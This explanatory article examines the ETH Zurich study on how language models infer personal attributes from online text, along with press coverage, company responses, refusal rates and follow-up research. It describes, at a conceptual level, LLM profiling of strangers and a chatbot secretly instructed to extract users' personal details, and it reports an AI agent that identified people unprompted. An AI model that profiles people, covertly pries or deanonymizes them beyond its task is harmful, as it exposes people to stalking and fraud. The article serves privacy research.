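# How the press, AI companies and privacy experts received Robin Staab's findings on what language models can infer about people

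## What did the ETH Zurich study test, and what did it find?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. They can also read a stranger's online comments and guess where the writer lives, how old they are or what they earn, even if the comments don't state any of this outright. Researchers call this attribute inference. In October 2023, four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, published a study measuring how well the models of the day could do it. Wired and other outlets reported on the study within days.

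Robin Staab, the lead author, had begun a doctorate at ETH only that July, under the computer scientist Martin Vechev. They wrote the paper with two colleagues, Mark Vero and Mislav Balunović.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) addressed a gap in earlier work. Most privacy research on language models had dealt with memorization, in which a model stores passages from its training text and may later repeat them. If somebody's address is in the training text, the right prompt may get the model to repeat it. Attribute inference, by contrast, can work on text that is entirely new to the model, because the model has to supply only general knowledge about the world.

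The paper's best-known example is a comment from someone who complains about an intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, guessed Melbourne, which is well known for this unusual maneuver (a right turn that drivers start from the left-hand lane). All the examples printed in the paper are synthetic, though the researchers kept them close to real Reddit comments. In another, a Swiss writer mentions having had to do "obligatory RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male.

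The authors also checked whether the models had memorized the test material. They took the 720 longest comments in their dataset, gave the models the beginning of each one and asked for the rest word for word. Then they read every continuation that came close to the original. They found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and three other snippets common on the internet, and concluded that the models had not memorized the comments. They couldn't run this check on Anthropic's Claude models because their access was limited.

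The researchers considered two kinds of abuse. In one, someone collects a person's posts, gives them to a model and asks for a profile. This takes no technical skill beyond collecting the posts. In the other, a chatbot's operator secretly instructs it to chat pleasantly about beer or traffic while asking questions designed to reveal where the user lives and how old they are.

### The dataset and the scores

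Testing the first kind of abuse required real posts with known answers. Few such collections existed, so the researchers built their own, PersonalReddit, from 5,814 comments that 520 users of the discussion site Reddit wrote between 2012 and early 2016. They took comments only from 381 subreddits (the site's topical forums) that they thought likely to reveal personal attributes, many of them forums for particular cities, states and countries. The profiles are short, averaging about eleven comments.

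Two people then spent a week, about 112 working hours between them, reading the profiles and recording what they could about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Each value they recorded, such as "Melbourne", is called a label, and the study treated it as the right answer. They also gave each label two scores from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard it was to work out.

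The researchers gave nine models the same comments, asked them to play "a guessing game", and told them to reason step by step and offer three guesses for each attribute. For sex, income, education and relationship status, the models chose from a list. An exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. For places and occupations, where the wording can differ, GPT-4 compared the guess with the label, and a person judged the remaining cases.

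Of the models tested in 2023, GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses did so 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). Scores rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

Early coverage gave slightly different figures because it used the first version of *Beyond Memorization*, which went online on 11 October 2023 and reported 84.6% and 95.8%. Staab and colleagues revised the paper in May 2024. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, now gives the top-3 figure as 95%, but the researchers' project page still lists 95.8%. The difference does not affect the argument.

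The finding that GPT-4 was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than people was also widely repeated. GPT-4 processed the whole dataset in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The researchers spent 112 hours on labelling, which would have cost roughly $2,250 at an assumed $20 an hour. Part of GPT-4's speed advantage comes from sending eight requests at once. The gap is smaller on a single profile, which takes GPT-4 five to twenty seconds and a person a few minutes. The larger ratio is more relevant to anyone processing thousands of profiles.

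### What "85%" means

The 85% figure is GPT-4's accuracy on the personal details that annotators had labeled with enough certainty, not the share of all of a Reddit user's details that it could work out. With 520 profiles and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible details. The annotators labeled 1,184 of them, and the main test kept only the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3, described in the paper as "quite certain". That is about two per profile, or a quarter of the total.

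GPT-4 got about 911 facts right out of the 1,066 that a careful human reader had thought inferable. That is 22% of all 4,160 facts. The true figure could be higher, since the model may also have been right about some of the facts that the annotators left blank, but there were no answers to check those guesses against.

The labels are also spread very unevenly. The following counts come from the paper's appendix, and the shares are simple division.

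| Attribute | Labels in the main test | Share of the 520 profiles | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 54% | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 8% | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 32% | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 45% | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 23% | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 14% | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 22% | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 8% | 62.5% |

More than a quarter of the labels concern sex, where GPT-4 had only two options and scored highest. If all eight attributes counted equally, its average would be about 81%. The income score is based on 40 answers, 25 of them correct, and the annotators could not estimate income with reasonable certainty for more than 90% of the profiles.

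The choice of subreddits also favors people who are easier to profile. Someone who posts in the forum for Houston is easier to locate than someone who posts only about chess. The study therefore does not measure how often a model could profile an arbitrary person, and its authors did not design it to. This limitation matters a good deal to someone trying to learn one particular stranger's income, but less to a fraudster searching a hundred thousand accounts, who can keep only the ones that reveal something.

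### Whose answers count as right

A more serious objection is that the labels are the researchers' own judgements, which no Reddit user ever confirmed. If an annotator reads a comment about bra prices and writes "female", and GPT-4 does the same, that counts as a success whether or not the writer was a woman. The 85.5% figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with two researchers. The study also has no human score to compare with GPT-4's, because the researchers' labels served as the correct answers.

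Staab and colleagues give some reasons to trust the labels. They discarded those the annotators were unsure of. Unlike the models, the annotators could see which subreddit a comment came from and could use a search engine, and 51 labels depended on the subreddit's name alone. The researchers compared two people's labels for about a quarter of the dataset, and the two agreed on 222 of 246. Only seven of the other 24 were outright contradictions. GPT-4's first guess was right for 92.7% of the 222 agreed labels. The researchers chose not to hire more annotators because that would have meant showing real people's profiles to contract workers.

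This makes careless labelling an unlikely explanation for the result. It cannot rule out a shared mistake, since two people and a model may all draw the same wrong conclusion from a stereotype. Outsiders cannot check for either problem because the researchers have kept the dataset private to protect the people in it. *SPARC* (2026) describes other ways to get the answers. RedDust, a dataset from 2020, already had labels for more than 300,000 Reddit users, drawn from statements they had made about themselves.

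The paper contains one test with independently labelled answers. Staab's team gave GPT-4 a set of English tweets from the 2018 edition of a yearly competition in author profiling, the older research field of predicting a writer's traits from their writing. GPT-4 identified the writer's sex in 90.2% of 1,900 cases. The best specialized system of 2018 had reached 82.2%, though on a different sample from the same contest.

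*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested the ETH group's direct-prompt method on 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in their flair, the short tag beside a username, after removing comments that gave the answer away directly. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, the method scored 92.1%. That score may not carry over to the 2023 study, because the two tests differ a lot. Each user in the newer test had written about 450 comments, some forty times as many as in PersonalReddit, and the scoring accepted any age range that contained the true age. Still, the result shows that for age and sex the guesses match what people report about themselves, and not only what researchers suppose. Income, education and occupation have had no comparable check.

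### Anonymized text and a prying chatbot

An obvious defence is to anonymize text by removing names, places, dates and similar details before others see it. Staab and colleagues ran all the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool set to mask every location, person, organization, event, date, age, number and sum of money it detected, even when its confidence was below 50%. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Another defence is for the model to decline to make such inferences, which it rarely did in 2023.

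The tool works on what people state but misses what they imply. It misses a clue like "hook turn", for example, because the phrase is neither a place nor a name. On the easiest labels, where the text more or less contained the answer, the language model's accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest it dropped only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but that is weak evidence because there were just thirteen labels, of which the model got nine right before and eight after. The middle levels are more reliable, and accuracy there fell by about 14 to 32 percentage points.

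Language models have since proved better at anonymizing text than the 2023 tool. Staab's group developed one such method, in which a model repeatedly edits a text based on what another model can still guess from it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that this method cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to 25.7% on a set of synthetic examples.

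The researchers thought it unethical to test the prying chatbot on real people, so GPT-4 played both parts. One copy had the hidden task of finding out the other's location, age and sex. The other played one of 20 invented users and had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the first copy's top guess was right 59.2% of the time: 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

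The authors call these numbers similar to GPT-4's results on PersonalReddit. That seems generous, since the scores for location and sex are 26 and 30 points lower, and random guessing would get sex right half the time. The artificial set-up also helps the attacker, because the researchers instructed the invented users to be specific and to let their answers "strongly reflect" their profiles. Real people might be more guarded, or might talk more freely. The experiment shows that someone could build such a bot with the technology of 2023, but it provides little evidence of how well the bot would work on the public.

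Real conversations reveal some personal information even without steering. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) covers the ChatGPT histories of 212 people in India. Inferences from those histories scored 0.78 for education level and 0.54 for age, where 1 is perfect.

### Newer models

The ETH group released 525 synthetic examples in place of PersonalReddit, and GPT-4 scored 73.7% on them in 2023. Later models have not scored higher. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* reports 71.2% for GPT-4o and 68.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Details of the set-up may explain some of the gap, and the examples probably limit how high any model can score, since no model can recover a fact that the text does not settle.

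Progress has been much clearer on a related task, identifying the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single recent Reddit comment, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked for the username. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 31% of comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. The comments were too recent for the model to have memorised them, but success depended on how much of a person's earlier writing it had probably seen in training. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, named none of the accounts that had not previously been active in the same subreddit. Identifying writers this way combines memory and inference, which the 2023 study was designed to separate.

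## How did the authors and the press describe the risk?

Wired published its article on 17 October 2023, six days after the preprint went online, and the technology site Ars Technica republished it. Business Insider's *Your friendly AI chatbot could know a lot about you* (2023) followed the next day and included a separate statement from Balunović. Other coverage included articles in TechXplore, Gizmodo (*ChatGPT can infer personal details from anonymous text*, 2023) and the German technology site The Decoder (*GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats*).

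Much of the coverage relies on the same few sentences, so the story's appearance in several outlets doesn't mean that several journalists confirmed it. Tech.co's *AI Chatbots Already Know Everything About You, Like It or Not* has the same quotations from Balunović and Vechev as Business Insider's article, and mentions the same unrelated study, which recovered typed text from the sound of the keys.

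The researchers mainly described a risk to people who post online, but many press reports presented it as a risk to people who use chatbots.

### What the researchers said

In the preprint, Staab and colleagues explained how an attacker could use a few harmless comments to hurt the person who wrote them. An attacker who has inferred someone's location, sex and age from their posts may be able to find their name. The preprint cites earlier research by Latanya Sweeney, who found that a handful of attributes such as location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half the US population. The attacker could look for a match in a public source such as voter records, then connect the name to anything else the posts reveal, including the person's mental health. Staab and colleagues mentioned political targeting, automated profiling and stalking as possible uses.

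Staab and his colleagues tested only the inference and did not try to identify anyone by name. Their scoring also accepted an age within five years of the labelled one, which is far less precise than a date of birth, so the model's guesses would narrow a search but not identify the person. Gizmodo accurately told readers that the guesses would not necessarily reveal a name but could help someone trying to unmask an anonymous user. The journalist Glyn Moody went further than the evidence in *Advanced AI Chatbots Can Now Infer Detailed Personal Attributes* (2023), a post on the blog of Private Internet Access, a company that sells VPNs. He wrote that the inferred attributes could identify precisely who had written the posts.

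Vechev told Wired, "It's not even clear how you fix this problem." He called it "much worse" than the leaking of training data and said such inferences could be used for scams and advertising profiles.

The paper supports the comparison in one respect, since inference, unlike memorization, can affect anyone whose writing a model receives. Inference also seems harder to fix. A developer can delete a stranger's address from the training data, but inference relies on general knowledge that people want a model to have, such as where drivers make hook turns. Still, memorization may well be worse for a person whose address leaks, because the leaked address is exact and an inference is a guess. "Much worse" makes most sense as a statement about how many people the problem can affect.

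Balunović, a doctoral student, focused on price, telling Business Insider that the best models were almost as accurate as people at this task and far faster and cheaper, and that anybody who leaves "textual traces on the internet" should be more concerned. This public statement is the closest to what the team measured, but its comparison with people is weak because the study had no human score. The preprint makes the same comparison, describing the models' results as "near-expert human performance".

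Staab, the first author, is nearly absent from the coverage. In the reports of autumn 2023, Vechev and Balunović spoke for the team. TechXplore's quotations from Staab look like answers from an interview, but they are sentences from the preprint, which four people wrote. This is a small fault, since Staab was one of the four.

In 2024, Staab published work on inferring personal attributes from images. In *SynthPAI*, a project to build a synthetic dataset for research on such inferences, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues summarized the 2023 study's question as whether adversaries could use language models to infer personal data from online texts that were not in the models' training data. Their summary does not mention chatbot users.

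### The guessing game

The team also built a website, LLM-Privacy.org, and Wired pointed its readers there. According to Moody, visitors read a short text modelled on real online comments and guess something about the writer, such as their location. They can then compare their guess with the answers of several language models.

DailyAI reprinted one of the site's examples. The writer has just arrived in a country with "the alps all around", has taken tram 10 for exactly eight minutes after landing, and is now close to an arena. They find the public transport better than in "the states" and hope to get some of the famous cheese. GPT-4 concluded that the writer was an American visiting Oerlikon, a district of Zurich. The cheese and the mountains suggest Switzerland, the tram number and the length of the ride narrow the location to Oerlikon, and the remark about the states suggests that the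 visitor is American.

The game explains attribute inference very well. People who would never read the paper's appendices can see for themselves that a tram number is a clue, and that a model may be able to identify more tram lines than they can. But the game is a poor guide to how often such inference works, because each round uses a text meant to reveal something about its writer, and most of what people write online isn't like that.

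### How posts became "chats"

In the study's main experiment, GPT-4 read comments that Reddit users had written for each other years before ChatGPT existed, rather than conversations with chatbots. The Decoder's headline nevertheless described GPT-4 as inferring income and location "from chats", and Gizmodo wrote of "seemingly benign chats". Business Insider's headline was about what "your friendly AI chatbot" might know. Tech.co exaggerated the finding most, warning readers that they could be giving away personal information whenever they used ChatGPT.

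Presenting the risk as one to chatbot users is the error in the coverage that most changes the meaning, because it alters who is in danger and from whom. In the main experiment, the attacker is a stranger with a copy of someone's posts, and the victim may never have used a chatbot. Tech.co advised its readers to be mindful of what they type into chatbots, which wouldn't protect that victim. DailyAI's advice to be more careful about what one says online fits the study better, though it can't protect comments already posted, such as those from 2012.

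The researchers had given the press some reason to connect the findings to chatbot conversations. Their abstract discusses the growing use of chatbots as well as Reddit profiles, and the prying-chatbot experiment was about conversation. They also pointed out that an attacker could analyze leaked messenger logs in the same way as public posts. A model that can recognize Melbourne in a Reddit comment could probably also recognize it in a question to ChatGPT.

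The two experiments produced different results, about 85% on Reddit comments and 59% in the simulated conversations. Someone who reads the first number under a headline about chats will wrongly think it applies to chats. The Decoder had such a headline, but its article avoided the confusion by describing the simulated conversations and giving their result as 60%. Gizmodo also described the prying chatbot separately, as a threat that might come next.

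Tech.co wrote that this threat was moving from "emerging" to "very real". The experiment offers little support for that, since the study found no such chatbot in use.

### Race and the restaurant

Gizmodo, Business Insider and Tech.co listed race among the things the models inferred about people, but race is not one of the eight attributes in PersonalReddit. The annotators did not label it, and the models were not prompted to infer it. DailyAI listed the eight correctly.

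The mistake likely comes from Balunović's best-known illustration, a hypothetical case in which someone mentions living near a certain restaurant in New York. A model might know which district the restaurant is in, recall the district's demographics, and conclude that the writer is very probably Black. Gizmodo reported that a model had actually received such a text and worked out that the user was Black, but the paper reports no such result. Gizmodo went on to suggest that a police or intelligence officer could use the same method to find out an anonymous commenter's race or ethnicity.

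The paper does test guesses about race, in an appendix that none of these reports mention. The test used 2018 US census records for people in New York State who were born outside the United States. The researchers gave GPT-4 each person's area, income and citizenship status, along with a code describing their work, and asked it to guess the person's race. They also had it guess place of birth, education, income and sex, each from a few other facts in the record. For each test, they took a sample of 1,000 people and compared GPT-4 with classifiers (simpler statistical programs) that they had trained on the remaining records.

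GPT-4 did better in all five tests than a program that always picks the most common answer. It almost matched the trained classifiers for place of birth, income and sex, but the authors do not make that claim for race or education.

The restaurant example has some basis. The Reddit experiment showed that GPT-4 can often infer a location from a text, and the census experiment showed that it can make better than trivial guesses about race from a location and a few other facts. The researchers did not combine the two steps, and errors in the first would carry over into the second. The accuracy of such a guess is also limited by the statistics behind it. If 70% of a district's residents are Black, a model that relies on the district alone and always answers "Black" will be wrong for 30% of residents, even if it always identifies the district correctly.

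This error also changes the meaning. It led readers to believe that researchers had measured how well a model infers race from ordinary comments, and race is among the most sensitive things anyone could infer about a person.

### What the percentages left out

Gizmodo gave GPT-4's accuracy as "between 85 and 95 percent". The lower number is how often the model's first guess was right (top-1 accuracy), and the higher one is how often any of its top three guesses was right (top-3 accuracy). Gizmodo's wording makes them sound like the range of a single score that is uncertain or varies from one user to the next.

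Allowing three guesses makes a correct answer much more likely when there are few possible answers. A model that names both options for sex cannot be wrong, and three guesses cover all but one of the four options for relationship status. The 95% figure is therefore a weak guide to what an attacker would learn, since the attacker still has to decide which guess to believe.

DailyAI explained both measures correctly, and The Decoder distinguished between them. For the second measure, one outlet reported 95.1% and the other 95.8%, because the preprint gave one figure in its results and the other in its abstract.

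More seriously, none of these outlets explained that the percentage covered only details that a human annotator had already worked out. Business Insider came closest, reporting that the researchers had gone through the profiles by hand and compared their findings with the models' guesses. Moody wrote that GPT-4 could reach 85% on typical social media texts, but the study cannot show this because of how the researchers chose the forums. Someone who knew only the headline figure could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 can discover six out of every seven facts about anyone who posts online. This omission and the confusion about chats probably did the most to make the finding look bigger than it was.

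Other errors are minor:

- Business Insider quoted Balunović as saying that the models were 100 times faster and 240 times cheaper than people. The paper has these the other way round. Moody made the same swap three weeks later without quoting Balunović, so it may have started with the researchers and not with a journalist. Either way the models are far faster and far cheaper.
- Business Insider and Tech.co wrote that the researchers had tested four models. They had tested nine, from four companies.
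- Tech.co reported that the other models "followed closely behind" GPT-4. The largest Llama 2 model scored 66%, almost 19 points lower.
- Business Insider and Tech.co presented the "hook turn" comment as the work of a real Reddit user, and DailyAI did the same with the tram comment. The first is a synthetic example and the second comes from the game, whose texts only imitate real ones. Readers still got a fair idea of the kind of clue involved, but they did not learn that the team had avoided exposing anyone.

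Tech.co also read a little too much into the models' refusals. Google's PaLM declined about one request in ten, which Tech.co called a "slight glimmer of privacy recognition". The researchers found that many of the refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a safety filter unrelated to privacy.

### Asking the chatbot itself

By 2026 journalists were telling the story differently, because chatbots such as ChatGPT can now draw on earlier conversations. Journalists can show what a model can infer by asking their own chatbot about themselves, instead of using a stranger's Reddit comments.

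In an early example from June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, shared the account of a ChatGPT user who had got the system to print out its notes on past chats. This required a paid plan and a setting that lets ChatGPT refer to the chat history. The long, oddly specific notes recorded that the user liked to request theatrical personas, including a very dramatic pelican and a walrus with a Russian accent, but still expected practical answers. They also recorded that the user tended to cross-check information on research-heavy topics.

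A year later the risk was the subject of a consumer column. Brian X. Chen's *4 prompts para descubrir lo que los chatbots de IA realmente saben* (2026) gave Argentine readers four prompts for finding out what ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had deduced about them, and warned that the answers could be unsettling. The Star had already published the column in Malaysia in July, as *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). In August, Rainer Schuldt's *This Tool Reveals What ChatGPT and Claude Know About You* (2026), in the German magazine Techbook, described an online tool that shows people what can be inferred from the traces they leave when they use ChatGPT.

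The latest round of articles also draws on different research. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Zannettou (2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory for 80 users, about 26 per person. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking. Of the entries, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained some psychological insight about the user.

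The study appeared in February, and the press took it up in October. Tech Times emphasized psychological profiling in its headline, *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Ben Werdmuller (2026) quoted those three percentages from a Futurism report, along with the observation that many people treat a chatbot like a coworker or friend and share personal things with it accordingly. Tech.co had used a nearly identical title three years earlier.

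The claim that chatbots profile their own users is a little closer to the truth now than in 2023, when it was a poor description of an experiment on old Reddit comments. ChatGPT's memory collects information about the person using it, usually without being asked. Saying that it collects "everything" is still an exaggeration, and these percentages describe what ChatGPT stores, not how well it guesses. Zannettou also found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. This suggests the entries are mostly faithful, but it doesn't show how much of the information users had told ChatGPT outright.

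The same uncertainty applies to Chen's prompts. Unlike the ETH annotators, readers who try them know the right answers and can tell at once whether the chatbot has got their age or job wrong. But they can't easily tell how it found out. If someone once asked ChatGPT for help with a lease in Melbourne, it could name their city without having to infer it from a mention of a hook turn.

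## How did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta respond?

Before publishing, Staab and colleagues contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and shared all their data with the companies. Researchers call this responsible disclosure, which means telling affected companies about a problem before telling the public, usually so that the companies can fix it first.

The paper reports that this led to an "active discussion" of what such inferences mean for privacy. It mentions no fix and no commitment from any company. Gizmodo quoted that phrase about the discussion in October 2023, and the researchers kept it when they revised the paper seven months later, apparently with nothing to add about the companies' response.

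### What the companies told reporters

OpenAI told Wired that it removes personal information from its training data, trains its models to reject requests for personal data, and accepts requests to delete such data. Anthropic pointed to its privacy policy, in which it promised not to sell personal data. Google and Meta did not answer Wired, and none of the four immediately answered Gizmodo or Business Insider. Business Insider had sent its questions outside business hours, so the lack of an immediate reply to it means little.

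OpenAI had already given the same three assurances in *Our approach to AI safety*, published on 5 April 2023, six months before the preprint. The Decoder noted at the time that the statement coincided with action against ChatGPT by Italy's data-protection authority. OpenAI said the three steps make its models less likely to produce responses containing private individuals' personal information. These steps address memorization, not the inference that the ETH study examined.

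Cleaning the training data would not have protected the commuter who got stuck waiting for a hook turn, because GPT-4 did not need any stored facts about that person. OpenAI has since described a tool called Privacy Filter, which masks names, phone numbers and email addresses before training while "preserving valuable context". Attribute inference depends on that context. Cleaning may do more to prevent models from naming anonymous writers, which relies partly on the training data.

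Deletion requests have a different weakness. When a stranger pastes someone's old comments into ChatGPT, the model makes its guess on the spot, in the stranger's account, and the person who wrote the comments will probably never see it. In its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI invites people to request correction or removal if they notice that ChatGPT has produced inaccurate information about them. This does little for the commuter, who is in no position to notice the guess and could be hurt by it if it is accurate.

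Anthropic's promise not to sell data covers Anthropic's own conduct. The attacker in the study's main experiment is a customer, who could use Claude to profile thousands of strangers without Anthropic breaking that promise. The promise is more relevant to the version of the story many outlets reported, in which the chatbot company learns about its own users.

### How often the models refused

Of the companies' claims, Staab and colleagues came closest to testing OpenAI's claim that its models reject requests for personal data. They counted how often each company's models declined to answer. Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7% of requests, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8%, and OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none.

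OpenAI's statement could still be true, because the company seems to have had a different kind of request in mind. Its consumer privacy page lists addresses and contact information as examples of the private details about real people that its models decline to provide. The ETH prompt didn't name anyone, so a model could reliably refuse to look up a named woman's phone number and still tell a stranger where an unnamed woman lives.

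Google's higher refusal rate is weak evidence of concern for privacy because, as the researchers suggested, a filter for sensitive topics may account for many of the refusals. The experiment's design supports that explanation. Every request used the same instructions, and only the comments changed from one profile to the next. If the model had been refusing because of the profiling itself, it should have refused nearly every request rather than a tenth of them, so something in the comments probably triggered the refusals. The same reasoning applies to Claude's 2.8%.

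Newer models have been tested mostly on related tasks. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, given anonymized records and a second source with overlapping clues, would identify the people in the records. Claude 4.5 almost never refused an explicit request to identify someone, and GPT-5 refused at most a quarter of such requests, depending on the conditions. When the researchers asked only for an ordinary analysis, neither model refused, and in one set of 20 cases Claude 4.5 identified the right person 16 times without being asked to. These tests concern identity, but a model that will name someone would probably also infer their age.

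Ko and colleagues suppressed the behaviour by adding a privacy instruction to the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model, but the agents then did worse at their legitimate tasks. Any company that wants more refusals faces this trade-off, because much of what an attacker needs looks like normal work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) says refusals might help somewhat, but notes that its own method relies on innocuous steps such as summarizing a profile. It suggests that companies could also monitor how customers use the models.

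When chatbots do withhold information, they mostly withhold identifiers. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited what commercial chatbots reveal from their memory of past conversations. The chatbots refused 31.3% of the time when the information was an identifier and 4.8% when it was a preference. Google's Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy most often, in 27.5% of cases.

*InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that know private facts about their users and write routine messages for them. When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash never disclosed a protected fact directly. A recipient allowed one guess per message could still infer such facts, with a measured leakage rate of 21.0% for OpenAI's model and 13.0% for Google's. In this test, the models avoided the direct disclosure that OpenAI had described to Wired, but they did not prevent the inference that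 the ETH group had described.

### Rules and safety tests since 2025

OpenAI now has a written rule against this kind of profiling. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid customers to profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization. They also forbid evaluating or classifying individuals by their behaviour or personal traits, and list "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. A copy of the policies hosted by the software company Databricks shows that the rule was in place by November 2025.

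The rule more likely comes from European law than from the ETH study, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its policies or in their dated list of changes. The wording closely follows the ban on social scoring in the EU's AI Act, and the items listed around the rule, such as guessing people's emotions at work or predicting crimes from personality, match other practices that the Act prohibits. Those prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, four days after OpenAI updated its policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws".

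Someone who used ChatGPT to build profiles of Reddit users would probably break the rule, but how much the rule covers depends on the meaning of "sensitive", which OpenAI doesn't define there. Privacy laws often use the word narrowly. California's list of sensitive information includes health, religion, ethnic origin and precise location, but not age, income or home city, which are the kinds of facts the study measured. The ban on profiling may cover them anyway. OpenAI also allows law-enforcement and intelligence uses that it has reviewed and approved, so the rule could permit some versions of Gizmodo's scenario, in which an officer works out an anonymous commenter's race.

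OpenAI also tests how its models handle personal data before release, and publishes the results in system cards. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) reports a perfect score of 1.000 for both models in the category "personal data". The score is the share of responses that did not violate OpenAI's policy in a set of deliberately difficult conversations. The addendum doesn't describe what the category contains. If it consists of requests for home addresses, a model could score 1.000 and still guess the age and city of every anonymous writer. The result therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI has reduced attribute inference.

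OpenAI's older assurance about training data has hardly changed. The company again reports filtering the data to reduce personal information in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026.

### Training and advertising

Both the press and Vechev, who warned that companies could use such inferences for advertising profiles, raised the question of what chatbot companies do with their users' conversations. Since 2023, these companies have changed their practices considerably, mostly by using more of what people type.

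*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers, including all four companies in the ETH study. It concluded that all six now appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the only exception until September 2025, when it switched from using chats only if the user agreed to using them unless the user objects. It keeps chats for 30 days if the user objects and for five years otherwise. Meta offered no clear way to opt out.

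Training on chats mainly raises the older worry about memorization. King and colleagues quote Anthropic's assurance that it trains its models not to "disclose or repeat" personal data picked up in training. But they also cite Staab's work as a reason why removing names and addresses from chats does not fully protect users.

The companies' advertising practices have changed more. In April 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not use data for advertising or for "building profiles of people". According to the Wigington Intelligence blog post *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, the day after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. In its current US privacy policy, dated 18 May 2026, OpenAI reserves the right to use data, including prompts, to personalize ads for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings.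 Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads that December.

OpenAI still makes a narrower version of its 2023 promise. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, it says that it does not use training data to build profiles of individuals or personalize ads to them. OpenAI can keep this promise and still personalize ads, because the ads can draw on a user's account and chats without using the training data. A user who remembers the broader 2023 wording could easily miss the difference.

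The US privacy policy also includes this sentence: "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." This limits what OpenAI may infer from sensitive data, but it would not prevent inferences from ordinary chats. In the ETH study, models inferred personal facts from remarks about traffic and trams, which no privacy law would call sensitive. The policy permits OpenAI to use chats for advertising, but none of this shows that the company works out users' incomes to choose their ads.

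OpenAI openly infers one of the eight attributes in the study, age. It lists estimating a user's age among its uses of personal data, so that it can offer an "age-appropriate experience", and in the GPT-6 Astra card it describes stricter limits for anyone "known or predicted to be under 18". Telling minors from adults takes a more precise estimate than the ETH team required of GPT-4. The team allowed a five-year margin, so a guess of 16 for a 21-year-old would count as correct.

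## What did privacy experts and critics make of the findings?

Privacy specialists mostly accepted that language models can infer personal facts from ordinary text. They questioned how new this was, how much a model could find out, and whether the people affected could do anything about it.

### The award in Washington

On 27 February 2024, Staab and Balunović presented their work on Capitol Hill at an event held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. "Beyond Memorization" was one of nine papers to win the forum's annual award for privacy research useful to policymakers. According to Staab's website, ICLR had also made it a "spotlight", a distinction for a small share of accepted papers.

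The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2023* (2024), a digest of the winning papers, gives no specific reason for choosing this one. The judges looked for practical analysis of emerging issues that legislators and regulators could use. The digest reprints the paper's abstract, which gives accuracy figures without explaining that they cover only details the annotators had labelled. Most of the press coverage left out the same explanation.

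At the event, the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman asked whether AI companies could train their models to protect privacy. According to Judy Wang's *AI Audits, Equity Awareness in Data Privacy Methods, and Facial Recognition Technologies*, the forum's account of the evening, Staab and Balunović replied that there is a limit to what companies can do, because a model that infers less about people may also be worse at inference in general. They wanted people to know that these inferences are possible and to have tools for writing text that doesn't allow such inferences, and they did not consider training the models to protect privacy the solution.

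Another winner, the law professor Daniel Solove, proposed a different remedy. Many privacy laws give extra protection to "sensitive" data, such as data about health or religion. Solove argued that this approach fails because sensitive facts can be inferred from other data, and that the law should focus on harm and risk instead. The ETH study supports his point about inference, since its models inferred personal details from remarks as innocuous as the one about a hook turn.

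### What policy bodies took from the study

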